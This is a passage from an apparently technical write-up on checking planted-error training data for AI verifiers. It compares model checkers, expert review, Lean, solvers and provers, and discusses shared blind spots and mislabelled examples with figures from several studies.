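Suppose that 10% of planted errors are harmless, and that a checker keeps 95% of the real errors and 30% of the harmless edits. The share of harmless edits in the data then falls from 10% to 3.4%. A second checker with the same rates would lower it to 1.1% if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, but would leave it at 3.4% if it made exactly the same mistakes.

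*FormalRx* provides some evidence about a model checking its own work. Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an ordinary verifier, giving it the description and one Lean statement but not the original. It accepted 11% of the altered statements that it had kept in its own second pass. Its reported precision and recall imply that it also rejected about 45% of the unaltered ones. Its judgments depended on whether it could compare the two versions. A comparison makes a change easier to find, but it may also lead the model to assume that the change is an error.

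Nguyen and colleagues used models from two companies, but some doubtful edits remained there too. Neither study compares a checker from the planting model's family with one from another family on the same edits, so the benefit of switching families is unknown.

Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence that models tend to miss the same planted errors. They ran six models from different companies in the same reviewing software on 24 of the papers. The best model found 71.6% of the errors, and the six together found 83.3%. If the models' misses had been independent, all six would have missed only about 0.7% of the errors, rather than 16.7%.

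All six models may have missed the same errors because they share blind spots, or simply because some errors are harder to find. A third possibility is that many of these "errors" were not errors. In the manual audit, 7 of 40 edits (17.5%) were doubtful or wrong, which is close to the share that all six models missed. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether the two groups contained the same kinds of edit. Checking the edits that no model detected would be an easy way to find mislabeled examples.

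The checker can share blind spots with the verifier being trained. If neither can detect a certain real error, the checker discards the example, and the verifier never learns to detect that error. If both mistake a certain kind of correct step for an error, the checker confirms the label "wrong", and training reinforces the verifier's mistake. Nguyen and colleagues raise a related concern about testing. Models may plant and approve the kinds of error that models detect most easily, so a high score may not show that a verifier can detect the errors that matter most to experts.

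*FormalRx* gives some evidence for this concern. Training on its planted errors raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for detecting mismatches from 0.833 to 0.881 on errors from the same pipeline. On two collections of natural mismatches, the score rose from 0.565 to 0.596 on one and fell from 0.507 to 0.502 on the other. Those benchmarks contain different proportions of correct and incorrect statements, and one has known labelling problems, so shared blind spots do not explain all of the weak transfer.

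### Expert review

Experts are less likely to repeat a model's mistakes, and they can improve a failed example instead of discarding it. In some of the *FindTheFlaws* data, models introduced the flaws, and experts reviewed them and sometimes improved or rewrote them. The datasets also include descriptions of specific errors.

Experts don't always agree about planted errors. In *FormalRx*, pairs of experts independently judged 38 of the planted errors and reached the same verdict on 32 (84%). To measure how often reviewers confirm errors that aren't there, a developer can mix unaltered steps into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many they call wrong.

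Few developers can afford to have experts read every example, but they can combine cheaper checks that fail for different reasons. A true but useless remark may pass *SPC*'s continuation check as an error, but a reviewer who has to name a false claim in it should find none. A reviewer may also wrongly object to an unusual but correct step, but if a solver reaches the right answer from that step, that is evidence that the step is sound. Experts can then review the examples on which the checks disagree and a random sample of the rest.

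| Check | Standard enforced | Likely mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover tests whether the new conclusion follows | Validity of the conclusion | Discards bad reasons for sound conclusions; misses changes of meaning in translation | Low, but only for formal logic |
| Lean checks an altered proof | Compliance with the current version of Lean | Rejects sound proofs with outdated syntax | Low, but only for formal proofs |
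| Solver continues from both steps | Reachability for that solver | Discards errors the solver recovers from; keeps true steps that mislead it | Many continuations per step |
| Final answer must change | Reachability in one completion | Discards flawed reasoning with a right answer; can blame the wrong step | One completion and a known answer |
| Model reviews the edit | Whatever its instructions define | Keeps harmless edits that the planting model also misjudged | One or more model calls |
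| Expert reviews the edit | The expert's reading of the stated standard | Accepts a suggested error; disagrees with other experts | Highest, in skilled working time |
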